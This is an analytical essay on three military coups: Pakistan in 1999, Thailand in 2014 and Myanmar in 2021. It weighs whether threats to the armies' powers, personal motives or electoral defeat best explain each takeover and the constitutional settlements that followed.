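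Sharif's diplomacy is a fairly clear case of curtailment, since it would have taken control of India policy away from the army. Shah considers it the issue that brought civil-military relations to breaking point. But the fighting at Kargil had already ended the talks by the summer, so by October there was little left for a coup to stop. Kargil more likely mattered because it made Sharif want a new army chief and gave Musharraf reason to fear what would follow his dismissal.

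### The mission to Washington

In mid-September Sharif sent his younger brother, Shahbaz, to Washington, where he met senior officials including Strobe Talbott, the deputy secretary of state. Ahmed, in *A Friend for all Seasons*, dates the trip to 14 September. Hussain (2016), in *Musharraf’s Coup. October 1999*, dates it to the 17th and says Shahbaz pressed for a public warning against a coup. Ziauddin also went to Washington and, by Ahmed's account, told American officials that an ambitious military establishment threatened a moderate elected government.

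On 20 September an unnamed American official warned that the United States would strongly oppose any unconstitutional attempt to overthrow Sharif. Ahmed, writing just after the coup, thought American support had backfired by making Sharif more confident and the officers more resentful. She also thought that sending a serving general abroad on this mission had intruded on the army's internal affairs.

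Sharif then appeared to make peace. On 29 September he confirmed Musharraf in a second post, chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. Musharraf later suspected that this was meant to lull him.

### The afternoon of 12 October

Sharif waited until Musharraf was in the air and then appointed Ziauddin as army chief. President Tarar marked the file "seen" rather than "approved". Ziauddin knew that Aziz Khan and Lieutenant General Mahmud Ahmed, the commander of X Corps, would not accept him. Both were in Rawalpindi, where the army has its headquarters, and both had helped to plan Kargil. Ziauddin named replacements for them and began telephoning the other corps commanders. Lieutenant General Saleem Haider, his choice for X Corps, was playing golf and reached the prime minister's house too late to get in.

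Aziz Khan and Ahmed were playing tennis when a colleague rang to tell them that television had announced the army chief's dismissal. They went to headquarters and ordered 111 Brigade, whose battalions guarded both the president and the prime minister, to secure the two men's houses. A major took fifteen soldiers to the television station and kept the announcement off the six o'clock news. In response, Sharif sent his military secretary, who drew a pistol on the major, had the soldiers locked in a room and got the announcement back on the air. A larger force soon arrived and shut down the broadcast.

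Sharif also ordered Karachi airport to close and divert Musharraf's plane. Control tower staff received contradictory orders from civilian and military officials until troops from the Karachi corps took over and had the plane land safely. Ziauddin had only a small escort at the prime minister's house, and he told it to disarm after two of its commandos laid down their weapons. That night Ahmed and Aziz Khan asked Sharif to sign a paper dissolving the assemblies, but he refused.

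### A prepared plan or a reaction?

Musharraf called the takeover a countercoup, and in his memoir it reads like an improvised response to his dismissal. Other participants remember a good deal of preparation. Officers told Shah that Musharraf, Aziz Khan and Ahmed had worked out a contingency plan in late August or early September. Hussain, drawing on the journalist Owen Bennett Jones, describes a mid-September meeting at which Musharraf asked the corps commanders about Sharif's competence. They agreed he was performing badly but said they could not remove him without reasonable cause. Musharraf then asked what would happen if Sharif tried to dismiss him, and they agreed not to allow it.

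The preparations became more specific over the following weeks. Musharraf moved Haider, whom he did not fully trust, from a corps command to a staff job. He also retired the corps commander at Quetta, Lieutenant General Tariq Pervez, whom he suspected of passing information to Sharif. A company of commandos moved to an airbase near Rawalpindi under cover of a training exercise. Shortly before Musharraf left for Sri Lanka, he and his closest colleagues met and agreed that the army would take over if Sharif tried to remove him.

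Major General Shahid Aziz, the director of military operations, was one of those present. According to Zee News, his memoir says that 111 Brigade had received written instructions before 12 October. His account is credible because he helped run the coup and gained little by contradicting Musharraf's story. Haider also told Dawn (2009) that he believed the commanders had long been working on a coup, but said nobody had consulted him, so this is closer to an informed guess.

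Shahid Aziz's memoir apparently goes further and describes meetings about when to strike, which suggests that the generals might have moved even if Sharif had done nothing. But they are unlikely to have chosen 12 October in advance, since they were playing tennis that day while their leader was on a commercial flight that the government could divert. They seem to have had a plan that depended on what Sharif did.

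Musharraf was therefore right that he was reacting, but the officers had decided in September, weeks in advance, how they would react if Sharif dismissed him. The constitution allowed a prime minister to do so. The television announcement of the dismissal determined only the day of the coup. Before then, Musharraf had tried milder means. He sent Sharif the message "I am not Jehangir Karamat" through several intermediaries, and he told Shahbaz that he would not give up command of the army for a purely ceremonial promotion.

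### One general's job or the army's command

Musharraf, Aziz Khan and Ahmed had strong personal reasons to resist, since they stood to lose their posts and perhaps face trial. The other corps commanders had less at stake over Kargil, but they had also agreed in September to resist a dismissal. Officers who took part said that Sharif was politicising the army by firing a second chief to make it compliant, and that this would eventually break it up. They had voiced this grievance since Karamat's departure, so they did not invent it after the coup.

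The commanders' behaviour on the day was less principled. Several assured Ziauddin of their support or stayed uncommitted until they could see who was winning. Lieutenant General Tauqir Zia, who led the corps at Mangla, said they were thinking above all of the army's integrity, and that a rash choice for either side could have destroyed it. The choice should have been easy if they considered the dismissal itself intolerable, so they evidently cared even more about avoiding a split.

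Karamat's removal a year earlier helps to separate the threat to the army's control of its command from the threat to Musharraf himself. The same prime minister removed Karamat, and many officers were just as angry, but there was no coup because Karamat was willing to leave. The threat to the army's control was therefore not enough to produce a coup. The threat to Musharraf probably would not have been enough alone either, since he might not have won the commanders' agreement in September without the resentment over Karamat. Somebody organised resistance because Musharraf was personally in danger, and so many others went along with it because the institution was also threatened.

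### Why the dismissal failed

Sharif had the legal authority to replace the army chief, but he did nothing beforehand to weaken the people who could overrule him. Aziz Khan still ran the general staff, and Ahmed still commanded the troops around the capital. Even the soldiers guarding Sharif's house belonged to 111 Brigade. A Dawn columnist asked how the conspirators could not have known that the army kept an updated contingency plan for every kind of emergency.

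Sharif's choice of successor made the dismissal harder to enforce. As head of ISI, Ziauddin commanded no fighting formation, and two of his own deputies ignored his summons. The television announcement alerted Aziz Khan and Ahmed before the replacements Ziauddin named for them could take up their posts. The defence secretary was on his way to issue the formal notice of Musharraf's retirement when he heard about the troop movements and decided to wait. Musharraf's side later argued that the retirement had no legal force without the notice, and the Supreme Court accepted this.

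Secrecy mattered more because Sharif had already given the army so much warning. After he removed Karamat, the officers knew he might dismiss another chief, and the missions to Washington showed that he expected a fight. The army had a year to prepare for a second dismissal and lost none of its ability to resist one. Unlike Demirel, who had held back from retiring Turkey's commanders in 1980, Sharif bet that the army would obey whoever held the title of chief. Ziauddin blamed the army's disobedience on its training, which he said did not teach officers to disregard an illegal command.

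### The settlement of 2002 to 2004

The Supreme Court validated the coup in 2000 on condition that elections follow within three years. Before the elections, the ISI assembled a party allied with Musharraf, the Pakistan Muslim League (Quaid-e-Azam), largely from defectors from Sharif's party. Musharraf also introduced rules that barred anyone from serving more than twice as prime minister, which excluded both Sharif and Bhutto.

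In August 2002, two months before the vote, Musharraf issued the Legal Framework Order. It restored the president's power to dissolve the National Assembly and appoint the service chiefs, and created a National Security Council. A corps commander told Shah that the military wanted to bring back Zia's balanced system to avoid another Sharif with a "heavy mandate gone to his head". *In Genspeak, Unity of Command Means One Man Gives All Orders* (Haqqani, 2002) noted that Musharraf would keep the power to dismiss the prime minister even after elections.

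The new parliament was deadlocked over the order for a year. In December 2003 an alliance of Islamist parties agreed to support most of it as the Seventeenth Amendment. In return Musharraf promised to retire as army chief by the end of 2004 and to consult the prime minister when appointing service chiefs. He also had to give up constitutional status for the council, which parliament set up by ordinary law in 2004. The council was the kind of body that Karamat had lost his job for proposing, and its members included the president, the prime minister, other civilian leaders, the joint chiefs' chairman and the three service chiefs.

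The settlement reversed the Thirteenth Amendment almost point by point, which shows that the generals wanted back the powers it had taken from the presidency. It is weaker evidence that they staged the coup to regain those powers, because officers had wanted a similar system since Zia's time and had passed up a chance to restore part of it in 1997. Musharraf defended the council as a way to prevent coups: "If you want to keep them out, bring them in." But Turkey's commanders had sat on such a council since the 1960s and still staged coups in 1971 and 1980. Musharraf fell from power in 2008, but the Twenty-seventh Amendment has since strengthened the army chief's formal position further, as Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) describes.

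## Thailand 2014: a coup after six months of protest and court rulings

On 22 May 2014 General Prayut Chan-ocha, Thailand's army chief, overthrew a cabinet that had little power left. Thailand had no sitting parliament, protesters had disrupted government for months, and a court had removed the prime minister, Yingluck Shinawatra, two weeks earlier. Unlike Sharif, who had dismissed Musharraf, Yingluck had not tried to dismiss her army chief, and she had mostly left the army's affairs alone. But her party had tried to change the Senate, which the previous junta had designed to restrain governments like hers. The coup therefore fits the claim about curtailment only if the powers of the army's allies count as the army's own.

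### What the army kept after the 2006 coup

The army had already overthrown Yingluck's brother, Thaksin, in September 2006. Thaksin was a telecommunications billionaire who won landslides in 2001 and 2005, largely with votes from the poorer north and northeast. He had tried to promote friends and former classmates to key military posts, so the 2006 coup looks more like a defence of the army's command than the 2014 coup does.

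The junta that took power in 2006 replaced the constitution before it allowed elections. According to *The Military and Democratic Backsliding in Thailand* (Panduprasert 2019), which is based partly on interviews with officers and politicians, Thaksin's supporters had come to dominate the Senate when it was fully elected. The 2007 constitution created a Senate of 76 elected and 74 appointed members. Three judges and the heads of four watchdog agencies chose the appointed members, and the Senate in turn helped choose the members of those agencies and of the judges' courts. The prime minister, who had a say in appointing senators in the 1980s and 1990s, now had none.

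In one of its last acts, the junta also secured the army's control over promotions. The Administration of the Ministry of Defence Act of 2008 requires a seven-member committee to approve the appointment and transfer of generals. Five members are military: the supreme commander, the heads of the army, navy and air force, and the ministry's permanent secretary. The other two are the defence minister and deputy minister, so the officers can always outvote the government.

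Thairath Online's *Parliament Approves 2nd-3rd Readings of Defense Ministry Bill Draft by Cabinet* (2026) quotes an MP, Chayaphol Sathondee, who said that the law also obliges the defence minister to follow resolutions on military policy, command and the budget from a Defence Council full of generals. He was still objecting to this in September 2026, when the House of Representatives passed amendments to the law by 434 votes to none.

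### The army, the palace and the courts

Thailand's kings created a standing army in the late nineteenth century to secure their rule over the whole country. Officers helped end the absolute monarchy in 1932, but the military dictatorship of the late 1950s restored much of the palace's prestige. According to Panduprasert, the armed forces now regard protecting the monarchy as their primary duty. Prayut came from the Queen's Guard, an elite army unit, and several retired generals have joined the Privy Council, which advises the king. One of Thaksin's associates told Panduprasert that Prem Tinsulanonda, the retired general who headed the council, had the final say over every military reshuffle while Thaksin was in office.

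This tie also makes it harder for ministers to discipline officers. Sutin Klungsang, who became defence minister in 2023, proposed a law that would let a prime minister suspend anyone in the military suspected of plotting a coup. He said he had not proposed dismissal because the king appoints generals, according to Bangkok Post's *Move Forward seeks to rein in military super board*.

In *Mediating the Mayhem?*, written three months before the coup, Chambers (2014) called the palace the country's central institution and said that an "arch-royalist judiciary and armed forces" supported it. Judges often ruled against the politicians the army opposed, though they did not take orders from the army. In 2007 a tribunal set up by the junta dissolved Thaksin's party, Thai Rak Thai, and banned 111 of its executives from politics for five years. His supporters regrouped as the People Power Party and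 won the election that December. In 2008 the Constitutional Court removed two of their prime ministers, dissolved the new party and banned another 109 executives.

In 2008 the army refused to protect these governments from street protests. After judges removed the government, officers helped to win over enough of its MPs to make Abhisit Vejjajiva, the leader of the Democrat Party, prime minister without an election. Judges and officers could therefore replace a government without a coup.

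### Yingluck's truce with the generals

Thaksin's supporters still kept winning elections. Shortly before the July 2011 vote, army-owned television channels broadcast a message in which Prayut urged Thais to elect "good people" and avoid the same outcome as before. Yingluck's party, Pheu Thai, won 265 of the 500 seats.

Yingluck took care not to provoke the army. In 2011 she told an American embassy official that she was "working hard to win over the military" and was trying to do the same with the palace. Some observers suspected a secret bargain in which the establishment would let her govern as long as she left the army and the monarchy alone. They pointed to a rally against her in November 2012, led by a retired general, that failed because most of Thaksin's opponents stayed away. Panduprasert is cautious about this theory and notes that any such bargain must have broken down by the time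 of the much larger protests a year later.

In mid-2013 Yingluck made herself defence minister, her boldest move in dealing with the army. AFP's *Thai PM shuffles pack and takes key defence post* said the move gave her more influence over the force that had ousted her brother. But under the 2008 law she had only one of the seven votes on promotions, and Prayut kept his job.

### The amnesty and Senate bills

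The truce ended in late 2013 over an amnesty bill. Earlier drafts covered only ordinary people who had joined political protests. The version that passed the lower house would also have cleared Thaksin, who had gone into exile to avoid prison. A Pheu Thai politician told Panduprasert that Yingluck learned of the change only after the vote, and that palace figures who had warmed to her then turned against her.

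The same bill would have cleared Abhisit and his deputy, Suthep Thaugsuban, of charges over the 2010 crackdown on the Red Shirts, a mostly pro-Thaksin mass protest movement demanding an election. Their government had sent in troops, and more than 90 people died. But Suthep led the demonstrations against the amnesty and continued them after the government dropped the bill.

Pheu Thai was also trying to amend the constitution so that voters would elect every senator. On 20 November the Constitutional Court struck the amendment down. In an unusual step, the party rejected the judgment, which let protesters argue that the government had put itself outside the law.

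### From the protests to martial law

Suthep's movement, the People's Democratic Reform Committee, wanted to suspend elections and hand reform to an unelected "People's Council". Its campaign cost more than 10 million baht (about £245,000) a day, and Panduprasert doubts that small donations alone could have paid for it. In December all 152 Democrat MPs resigned. Yingluck dissolved the House and called an election for 2 February 2014.

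The Democrats boycotted the election, and protesters blocked polling stations in Bangkok and the south. The Election Commission, which had been reluctant to hold the vote, refused to set new dates for places where protesters had prevented voting. On 21 March the Constitutional Court annulled the election because voting had not taken place nationwide on a single day. On 7 May it removed Yingluck and nine other ministers over the transfer of a senior security official in 2011. The remaining ministers chose their colleague Niwatthamrong Boonsongpaisan as caretaker prime minister.

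Prayut's public statements revealed little about his intentions. In December he said that all options were open, but in February and again on 10 May he said that a coup would not solve the crisis. The army left the protests largely to the police until March, when it began placing bunkers around Bangkok. On 15 May attackers with guns and a grenade launcher struck a protest site. By then the violence had killed at least 28 people and injured 827, according to International Crisis Group's *A Coup Ordained?* (2014).

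On 20 May Prayut declared martial law under a 1914 act, although Panduprasert says the 2007 constitution did not allow an army chief to do this alone. The army insisted that the government was still in office. Over the next two days Prayut brought ministers, Democrats, protest leaders and Red Shirts together for talks. On the second afternoon he asked the justice minister whether the cabinet would resign, and the minister said it would not for the moment. Prayut then announced that he was seizing power, and soldiers detained the politicians in the room. He had first tried to get the cabinet to step aside, which would have been displacement on Finer's scale, and when that failed he moved to supplantment.

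### Whose powers were at stake

Almost none of the government's actions reduced the army's powers. The amnesty took nothing from the army and would have helped two politicians who had relied on the army in 2010. Yingluck lost her job over the transfer of the head of the National Security Council, which was outside the army's chain of command. Her move to the defence ministry came closest to reducing the army's powers, but it left the 2008 law and the officers' majority intact.

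The Senate amendment threatened institutions that the army relied on. An elected Senate would probably have had a pro-Thaksin majority, which could gradually have changed the membership of the courts and watchdog agencies. Thaksin had used his influence over the previous elected Senate in much the same way. The generals had created the appointed seats to prevent a repeat, so it is reasonable to count the amendment as an attempt to limit a veto that the army held through others.

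Defining the army's domain to include every institution that royalists value would make almost anything an elected Thai government does count as a curtailment, so the claim could never be proved wrong. The Senate amendment reasonably counts because it would have removed a specific safeguard that a junta had written. But the court blocked it six months before the coup, and the cabinet of May 2014 had no parliament in which to try again, so the army cannot have needed to seize power to stop it.

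But a future Pheu Thai government could have revived it, and another election would probably have produced one. International Crisis Group notes that parties aligned with Thaksin had won every general election since 2001. The army's allies could punish these parties after they won but had found no lasting way to keep them from winning.

### Why court rulings were no longer enough

Panduprasert asks why the establishment did not rely on the courts again, as it had in 2008, since a coup is riskier for officers and attracts more criticism from abroad. He thinks the answer is unclear but suggests that the courts had lost much of their authority. A group of law lecturers called Nitirat had won a following by criticising the Constitutional Court's rulings, and Pheu Thai had openly defied one of them. Each further ruling against Thaksin's side would have made the judges look less neutral.

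In May 2014 there was also no House to elect a replacement prime minister. When the court removed a prime minister in 2008, parliament was sitting, so the army could help to assemble a new majority there. Removing Yingluck only put another member of her cabinet in charge, and under the constitution, caretaker ministers had to stay until a new cabinet took over. A new cabinet required an election, which Suthep's movement would not allow and which Pheu Thai would very likely have won.

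The protesters and judges had therefore helped to create a deadlock that the judges could not end, because they could cancel an election or disqualify a minister but could not install a government. Turkey's commanders had faced a similar deadlock in 1980, but they had been pressing the politicians to end it, whereas in Thailand the army's allies had done much to cause it.

### Disorder, money, succession and elections

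The junta said it had acted to stop the violence, return the country to normal, push through reform and protect the monarchy. The violence was serious, but the army had been selective about which governments it defended from disorder. It used live ammunition against protesters who were demanding an election in 2010, but left the police to deal with those who were obstructing one in 2014. Disorder also doesn't explain why the army then seized power, because martial law had put soldiers in control of Bangkok's streets two days before the coup. Prayut may still have believed the violence would return unless somebody formed a government.

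Some officers seem to have had other reasons for turning against Yingluck. One, who later had links to the junta, told Panduprasert that he had supported her until late 2013, when corruption in her costly rice-subsidy scheme changed his mind. He said this the year after the coup, when he had good reason to justify it. But his account shows that an officer could come to favour a coup without citing any threat to the army.

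Chambers (2025), in *From Prayut "Heavy" to Prayut "Light" (2014–23)*, lists four unstated aims that he thinks suited the coup leaders better than the official ones. One was to increase the military's own resources and privileges, particularly those of senior officers. Coups can be profitable, since the generals of the 2006 coup had become chairmen of the national airline, the airports company and the port authority. But nobody was threatening the army's income in 2014, so this motive does little to explain why it acted when it did.

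According to Chambers, the junta leaders also aimed to consolidate their faction's control over the armed forces and police. Prayut was four months from mandatory retirement, which may have given him a personal reason to act soon. But the generals already had a majority on the promotions committee, so they did not need a coup to influence the choice of his successor.

Chambers also points to the royal succession. King Bhumibol was 86, and the Red Shirts had declared their affection for the crown prince at a rally near one of his residences. Royalists could well have feared having Thaksin's allies in office when the king died. The evidence for this is thin, partly because Thai law forbids open discussion of the subject. The succession had been approaching for years, so it explains the junta's reluctance to give up power better than it explains the timing of the coup.

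Repeated electoral defeat fits the evidence best. It overlaps with the remaining aim on Chambers's list, to reassert the dominance of the monarchy and the military over civilians such as the Shinawatras. McCargo (2015), in *Peopling Thailand's 2015 Draft Constitution*, notes that the Democrats had not won a general election convincingly since 1986. The generals who took power in 2006 had encouraged politicians to leave Thaksin's camp, but two parties linked to the junta won few seats in 2007 and then joined the pro-Thaksin coalition.

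CMI's *Thailand*, a commentary from a Norwegian research institute, says that the military also saw Thaksin's movement, the Red Shirts, as a new version of the communist insurgency it had fought in the 1970s. After 2006 the junta revived the Internal Security Operations Command, an agency founded in 1965 to fight communism, and used it to campaign against Thaksin among rural voters. By Pion-Berlin's tests this looks like conviction, since the army had acted on the idea years before using it to justify the 2014 coup.

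The most direct evidence of early planning comes from Suthep, who said in June 2014 that he and Prayut had discussed how to root out Thaksin's influence since 2010. Prayut denied it, and Suthep may have been exaggerating his own importance. Chambers nevertheless thinks the coup probably originated in late 2010, when senior officers saw that a pro-Thaksin party had a good chance of winning the next election. If he is right, the idea predated Yingluck's government and both of its controversial bills. But discussing how to weaken Thaksin is not the same as deciding on a coup, and there is no reliable record of when Prayut decided to stage one.

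### The 2017 constitution

The junta, called the National Council for Peace and Order, believed that the generals who staged the 2006 coup had wasted their chance to dismantle Thaksin's electoral machine. Prayut became prime minister himself in August 2014. A committee set up under the junta drafted a constitution, but a second body, appointed by the junta, voted it down in September 2015. McCargo argues that the generals sabotaged the draft because the committee wanted loyal, active citizens who would monitor politicians, whereas the army wanted people to stay out of politics.

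Voters approved a second draft in a 2016 referendum. The preamble, translated in Constitute Project's *Thailand 2017* (2017), records that they also approved an "additional issue". This was a proposal to let the Senate vote with the House on the choice of prime minister for the first five years. The preamble also records that, after the referendum, the prime minister took the draft back from the new king, Vajiralongkorn, for further changes.

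The settlement replaced the half-elected Senate with 250 members whom the junta selected for a five-year term. Six seats went to the heads of the armed forces and police and the top official at the defence ministry. The House had 500 members, so a prime minister needed 376 of the 750 votes in the two chambers. A candidate backed by every senator needed only 126 MPs, while one whom the senators opposed needed about three-quarters of the House. The senators' votes helped Prayut stay on as prime minister after the 2019 election.

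The 2007 constitution had relied mainly on courts and watchdog agencies to restrain a government after it took office. The new constitution also let appointed senators stop a government from taking office. The courts kept their role, and the preamble lists "preventing or solving national crises" among the duties of judges and independent agencies. The generals had less reason to strengthen their control over promotions, and the committee of five officers and two ministers remained in place.

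## Myanmar 2021: a coup by an army whose veto was intact

On 1 February 2021 Myanmar's armed forces arrested the country's elected leaders, hours before a new parliament was due to hold its first session. Myanmar's generals had their own seats in parliament, whereas Thailand's had depended on judges and appointed senators to restrain governments they disliked. In March 2020 Myanmar's generals had used those seats to defeat every proposal that would have reduced their powers. No election could take this veto away from them, so it is hard to see why they abandoned the system that gave it to them.

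### What the 2008 constitution protected

Soldiers had ruled Myanmar directly or indirectly since 1962. In 1990 they allowed an election, lost it to Aung San Suu Kyi's National League for Democracy (NLD), and refused to hand over power. They prepared their next withdrawal more carefully. They wrote a constitution, put it to a referendum in May 2008, and handed power to a government led by a retired general in 2011.

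*Myanmar 2008*, Constitute's English text of the constitution, gives the armed forces the right to administer and judge all their own affairs. The commander-in-chief controlled the police as well as the army, and he chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. These ministers could remain serving officers, and the president had to coordinate with the commander-in-chief before removing one. The NLD tried and failed to change both rules, as ConstitutionNet's *Myanmar 2008 Constitution Amendment Proposals and Voting Results of Union Parliament* (2020) records. Parliament had little real control over the defence budget, and two military conglomerates gave the armed forces their own income.

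The commander-in-chief also appointed 166 of the 664 members of parliament. International IDEA's *Myanmar* quotes the rule for amending the main provisions, which required the approval of "more than seventy-five percent of all the representatives", followed by a referendum. Three-quarters of 664 is 498, the number of elected seats, so an amendment backed by every elected member would still fail by one vote unless a soldier also voted for it. The amendment rule was itself one of the protected provisions.

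Another clause, section 59(f), barred anyone with a foreign spouse, parent or child from becoming president. Suu Kyi's late husband was British, as are her two sons.

The constitution also contained a lawful route back to military rule. If insurgency, violence or "wrongful forcible means" threatened the country's sovereignty, the president could declare a national emergency and transfer all legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief for a year. The president first had to coordinate with the National Defence and Security Council. The armed forces controlled six of the council's eleven seats, but they still needed a president willing to make the declaration.

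### A majority with a third of the elected seats

The army could block amendments by itself, but it needed an allied party to govern. The constitution made governing with an ally fairly easy. The elected members of each house nominated one vice-president, the military members nominated a third, and the whole parliament chose one of the three as president.

Choosing the president and passing ordinary laws required a majority of the 664 members, or 333 votes. Soldiers held 166 seats, so the army and its ally needed only 167 of the 498 elected seats (33.5%), while a party without the army's support needed 333 (66.9%).

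The armed forces had created the Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) as their ally. It won the 2010 election, which the NLD boycotted and which was widely regarded as a sham. In November 2020, according to Al Jazeera's *Why Myanmar’s military seized power in a coup*, the USDP won 33 seats and the NLD won 396. The soldiers and the USDP together would have had 199 votes, 134 short of a majority.

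But the USDP had already lost badly in 2015. *The Untouchable Articles in Myanmar's Constitution* (San Yamin Aung, 2020) reported that the soldiers and the USDP together held about 31% of seats in parliament just before the 2020 election. Afterwards they would have held 30%. The election barely changed the balance in parliament, but it showed that the army's ally was not recovering.

### Disputes under the NLD, 2016–2020

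The NLD took office in 2016 and quickly got around section 59(f). It used its majority to pass an ordinary law creating the post of state counsellor, from which Suu Kyi led the government. The legal scholar Melissa Crouch writes in *Myanmar, explained* that the military members refused to vote on the bill. They complained that the majority was bullying them, and Min Aung Hlaing, the commander-in-chief, kept questioning whether the post was constitutional, but the army let the law stand.

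In January 2017 an assassin at Yangon airport killed Ko Ni, a lawyer who advised the NLD and spoke publicly about changing the constitution. Crouch writes that the killing discouraged discussion of constitutional reform and that the party took it as a strong warning. The person said to be chiefly responsible was still at large in 2021, so it would be wrong to count the murder as the army's response to the new post.

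Suu Kyi also avoided convening the National Defence and Security Council, although Min Aung Hlaing repeatedly asked her to. The NLD apparently feared that the officers on the council would press the president to declare an emergency, perhaps over the violence in Rakhine State, and that the army would then take over lawfully. Not convening the council denied the army a possible means of defence without amending the constitution. The army objected but did not force a meeting.

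By January 2019 the government had also moved the General Administration Department out of the home affairs ministry and under civilian control. The department ran local administration down to about 16,000 urban wards and groups of villages, so the move really did reduce the army's reserved domain. The army did not resist, possibly because former officers still filled the department and the generals did not think the move worth opposing.

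In March 2020 the NLD openly challenged the army's central powers. It proposed cutting the army's share of seats from 25% to 15% after the 2020 election, 10% after 2025 and 5% after 2030. It wanted constitutional amendments to need only two-thirds of the elected members, a threshold the party could have met alone. It also proposed repealing section 59(f), ending the commander-in-chief's right to take power in an emergency and removing the immunity of former junta members.

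The proposal on seats received 404 votes, about 62%, and the one on the amendment threshold received 414, about 64%. San Yamin Aung counts 114 NLD proposals, of which only four minor ones passed. An army colonel co-sponsored one of the four, a small change to the wording on regional ministers, and it won 591 votes. One of the army members' own proposals would have extended the ban on foreign relatives to ministers, threatening Suu Kyi's place in the cabinet. It received only 225 votes, so although the army could stop the NLD from rewriting the constitution, it could not rewrite the constitution itself.

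### The quarrel over the 2020 election

After the election, the army claimed to have found about 10.5 million suspect votes, and the USDP's candidates filed 174 complaints. Noel notes in *Unconstitutionality of the 2021 Military Coup in Myanmar* that the army never produced concrete evidence of fraud and that independent observers considered the results credible. The election did have serious faults that were not part of the army's complaint, including the exclusion of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority.

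On 11 January 2021, 203 members of parliament, 160 of them soldiers, asked for a special session on the fraud claims. The speaker refused the next day. Noel argues that the speaker was free to refuse, but under the constitution the speaker "shall convene" a special session if a quarter of members require one, and 203 is more than a quarter of 664. The army's complaint about the refusal therefore seems reasonable. But the session could not have overturned the result, because the constitution makes the election commission's decisions final. The president appoints the commission, so the army had little reason to regard it as neutral.

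The army then turned to threats. On 27 January Min Aung Hlaing raised the possibility of repealing the constitution, although the army later said the media had misinterpreted him. That week the army demanded that the NLD postpone the new parliament while officials reviewed the results. Jaffrey (2021) reports in *End of Myanmar's Rocky Road to Democracy?* that talks broke down when NLD leaders refused. On 28 January the commission rejected the allegations of fraud.

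The army still had one legal route open. The USDP and another party formed by former generals had taken the president and the election commissioners to the Supreme Court, which held a preliminary hearing on 29 January and had 14 days to decide whether to admit the case. Crouch (2021), in *Myanmar coup on the pretext of a constitutional fig leaf*, points out that the chief justice was a former military officer. The army did not wait for the ruling. By the time it came, the new parliament would have met and could have started choosing a president, so the army may have cared more about stopping that than about winning in court.

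### Fear that the veto would not be enough

The army had used its veto successfully less than a year before the coup. Its members of parliament had also helped defeat a 2015 attempt to lower the threshold for constitutional amendments from 75% to 70%. Ryan and Powers (2021), in *Myanmar's military distrusts the country's ruling party*, ask why the army resorted to a coup when it could still block the NLD. They think it did so mainly because it increasingly doubted that it could protect its interests as relations with the NLD got worse.

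Jaffrey also thinks the generals were worried about the future. By her account, the NLD had mostly avoided confrontation and left security policy to the army. In 2019 Suu Kyi had gone to the International Court of Justice to defend Myanmar against charges of genocide over the army's treatment of the Rohingya. Jaffrey argues that the amendments of March 2020, though certain to fail, alarmed the generals because they reopened a subject the generals considered closed, won votes from smaller parties and were popular with the public.

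None of this could have removed the veto by lawful means. Even if the NLD had won every elected seat, it would have needed a soldier's vote, and the commander-in-chief chose the soldiers. If the army feared that the NLD would eventually outvote it on the constitution, it was mistaken.

The generals had better reason to worry about what the NLD could do without amending the constitution. It had created the state counsellor's post by ordinary law, taken over local administration and declined to call a council on which the army had a majority. The army could veto changes to the constitution's wording but had little control over how the government used the constitution. Bridget Welsh, a political scientist quoted by Al Jazeera, similarly said that a larger NLD majority on ordinary laws would weaken the army's bargaining position. If so, the generals faced a version of the commitment problem,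 because the NLD could not easily commit to stop weakening the army in these ways.

There is some evidence that officers had these worries before the coup. They objected to the state counsellor's post in 2016 and kept asking for the council to meet, so they did not invent these grievances in 2021. But they justified the coup by citing the election. No known minutes or private letters show which concern mattered more to them.

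### An allied party that could not win

Ryan and Powers draw on research by the political scientist Darin Self, who finds that armies are more willing to give up power when they trust a party that is strong enough to win free elections. Where their allies are too weak, armies rely on constitutional rules to limit the winners. Myanmar's army had tried both methods. It could block amendments under the constitution, but it could not gain the presidency unless its allied party, the USDP, did better in elections.

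Crouch told Al Jazeera that the army had realised it had no lawful way to regain the presidency. This explanation is persuasive, since the army could have made Min Aung Hlaing president without a coup if the USDP had won just a third of the elected seats. Thailand's junta had set a lower threshold for its allies. After 2017, a candidate for prime minister who was backed by every appointed senator needed the support of only about a quarter of the elected House.

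However, the USDP's defeat in 2015 had been nearly as heavy, and the army had let the NLD take office. It had even added to its ally's troubles that August by supporting a purge that removed the USDP's leader, Thura Shwe Mann, who was said to be forming an alliance with Suu Kyi. The army seems to have concluded that it could accept a USDP defeat.

A second defeat was probably harder for the generals to accept because they could not dismiss it as the novelty of voting for Suu Kyi. The NLD gained seats even though it had made little progress towards ending the country's ethnic conflicts and the army's members had spent years attacking the NLD's competence. The generals could no longer expect voters to turn to the USDP after seeing the NLD govern.

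### Min Aung Hlaing's retirement and legal exposure

The other important difference between 2015 and 2021 was that Min Aung Hlaing was due to reach the compulsory retirement age of 65 in July 2021. He had already avoided retirement once, when the army extended his term by changing its service law in 2014. According to Crouch, he had long wanted to be president, and after the NLD's first victory he began to build a public image. He visited monasteries and met foreign dignitaries, and one of the Facebook pages promoting him had 1.3 million followers.

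Min Aung Hlaing also had reason to fear leaving command. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, and UN investigators concluded that it had acted with genocidal intent. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on him. The immunity clause that the NLD had tried to delete covered the juntas that ruled before 2011, so it did not clearly protect him over the 2017 expulsions. He was safe at home while the army judged its own members, but after he retired his safety would have depended partly on his successor.

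Campaigners also suggested a financial motive. Justice for Myanmar said that the businesses of Min Aung Hlaing's children had profited from access to state resources while he was commander-in-chief, and that the family could lose this income if democratisation continued. Mark Farmaner, of Burma Campaign UK, called the takeover "a Min Aung Hlaing coup, not just a military coup". Both groups were campaigning against the generals, and neither offered evidence of what Min Aung Hlaing was thinking. Personal motives still explain the timing of the coup better than anything else.

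The explanation that Min Aung Hlaing staged the coup to avoid retirement has two weaknesses. The army had changed the retirement rules in 2014 and might have found a way to do so again, in which case he did not need a coup to keep his post. His wish to avoid retirement also doesn't explain why other officers went along with him, since most of them were not about to retire and some stood to gain from his departure. Pakistan's corps commanders had supported Musharraf in 1999 partly because they thought Sharif was threatening the army as well as its chief. Something similar probably happened in Myanmar, where Min Aung Hlaing had a personal reason to act before July and the NLD's second landslide made it easier to persuade his colleagues that the army also had something to lose.

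### Did the generals misjudge the public?

The generals may have expected the coup to be easier than it was. They promised new elections after a year, which suggests that they hoped to rewrite the rules and return to managed civilian government, as Thailand's army had done. The coup instead led to a civil war, so they evidently misjudged its consequences badly.

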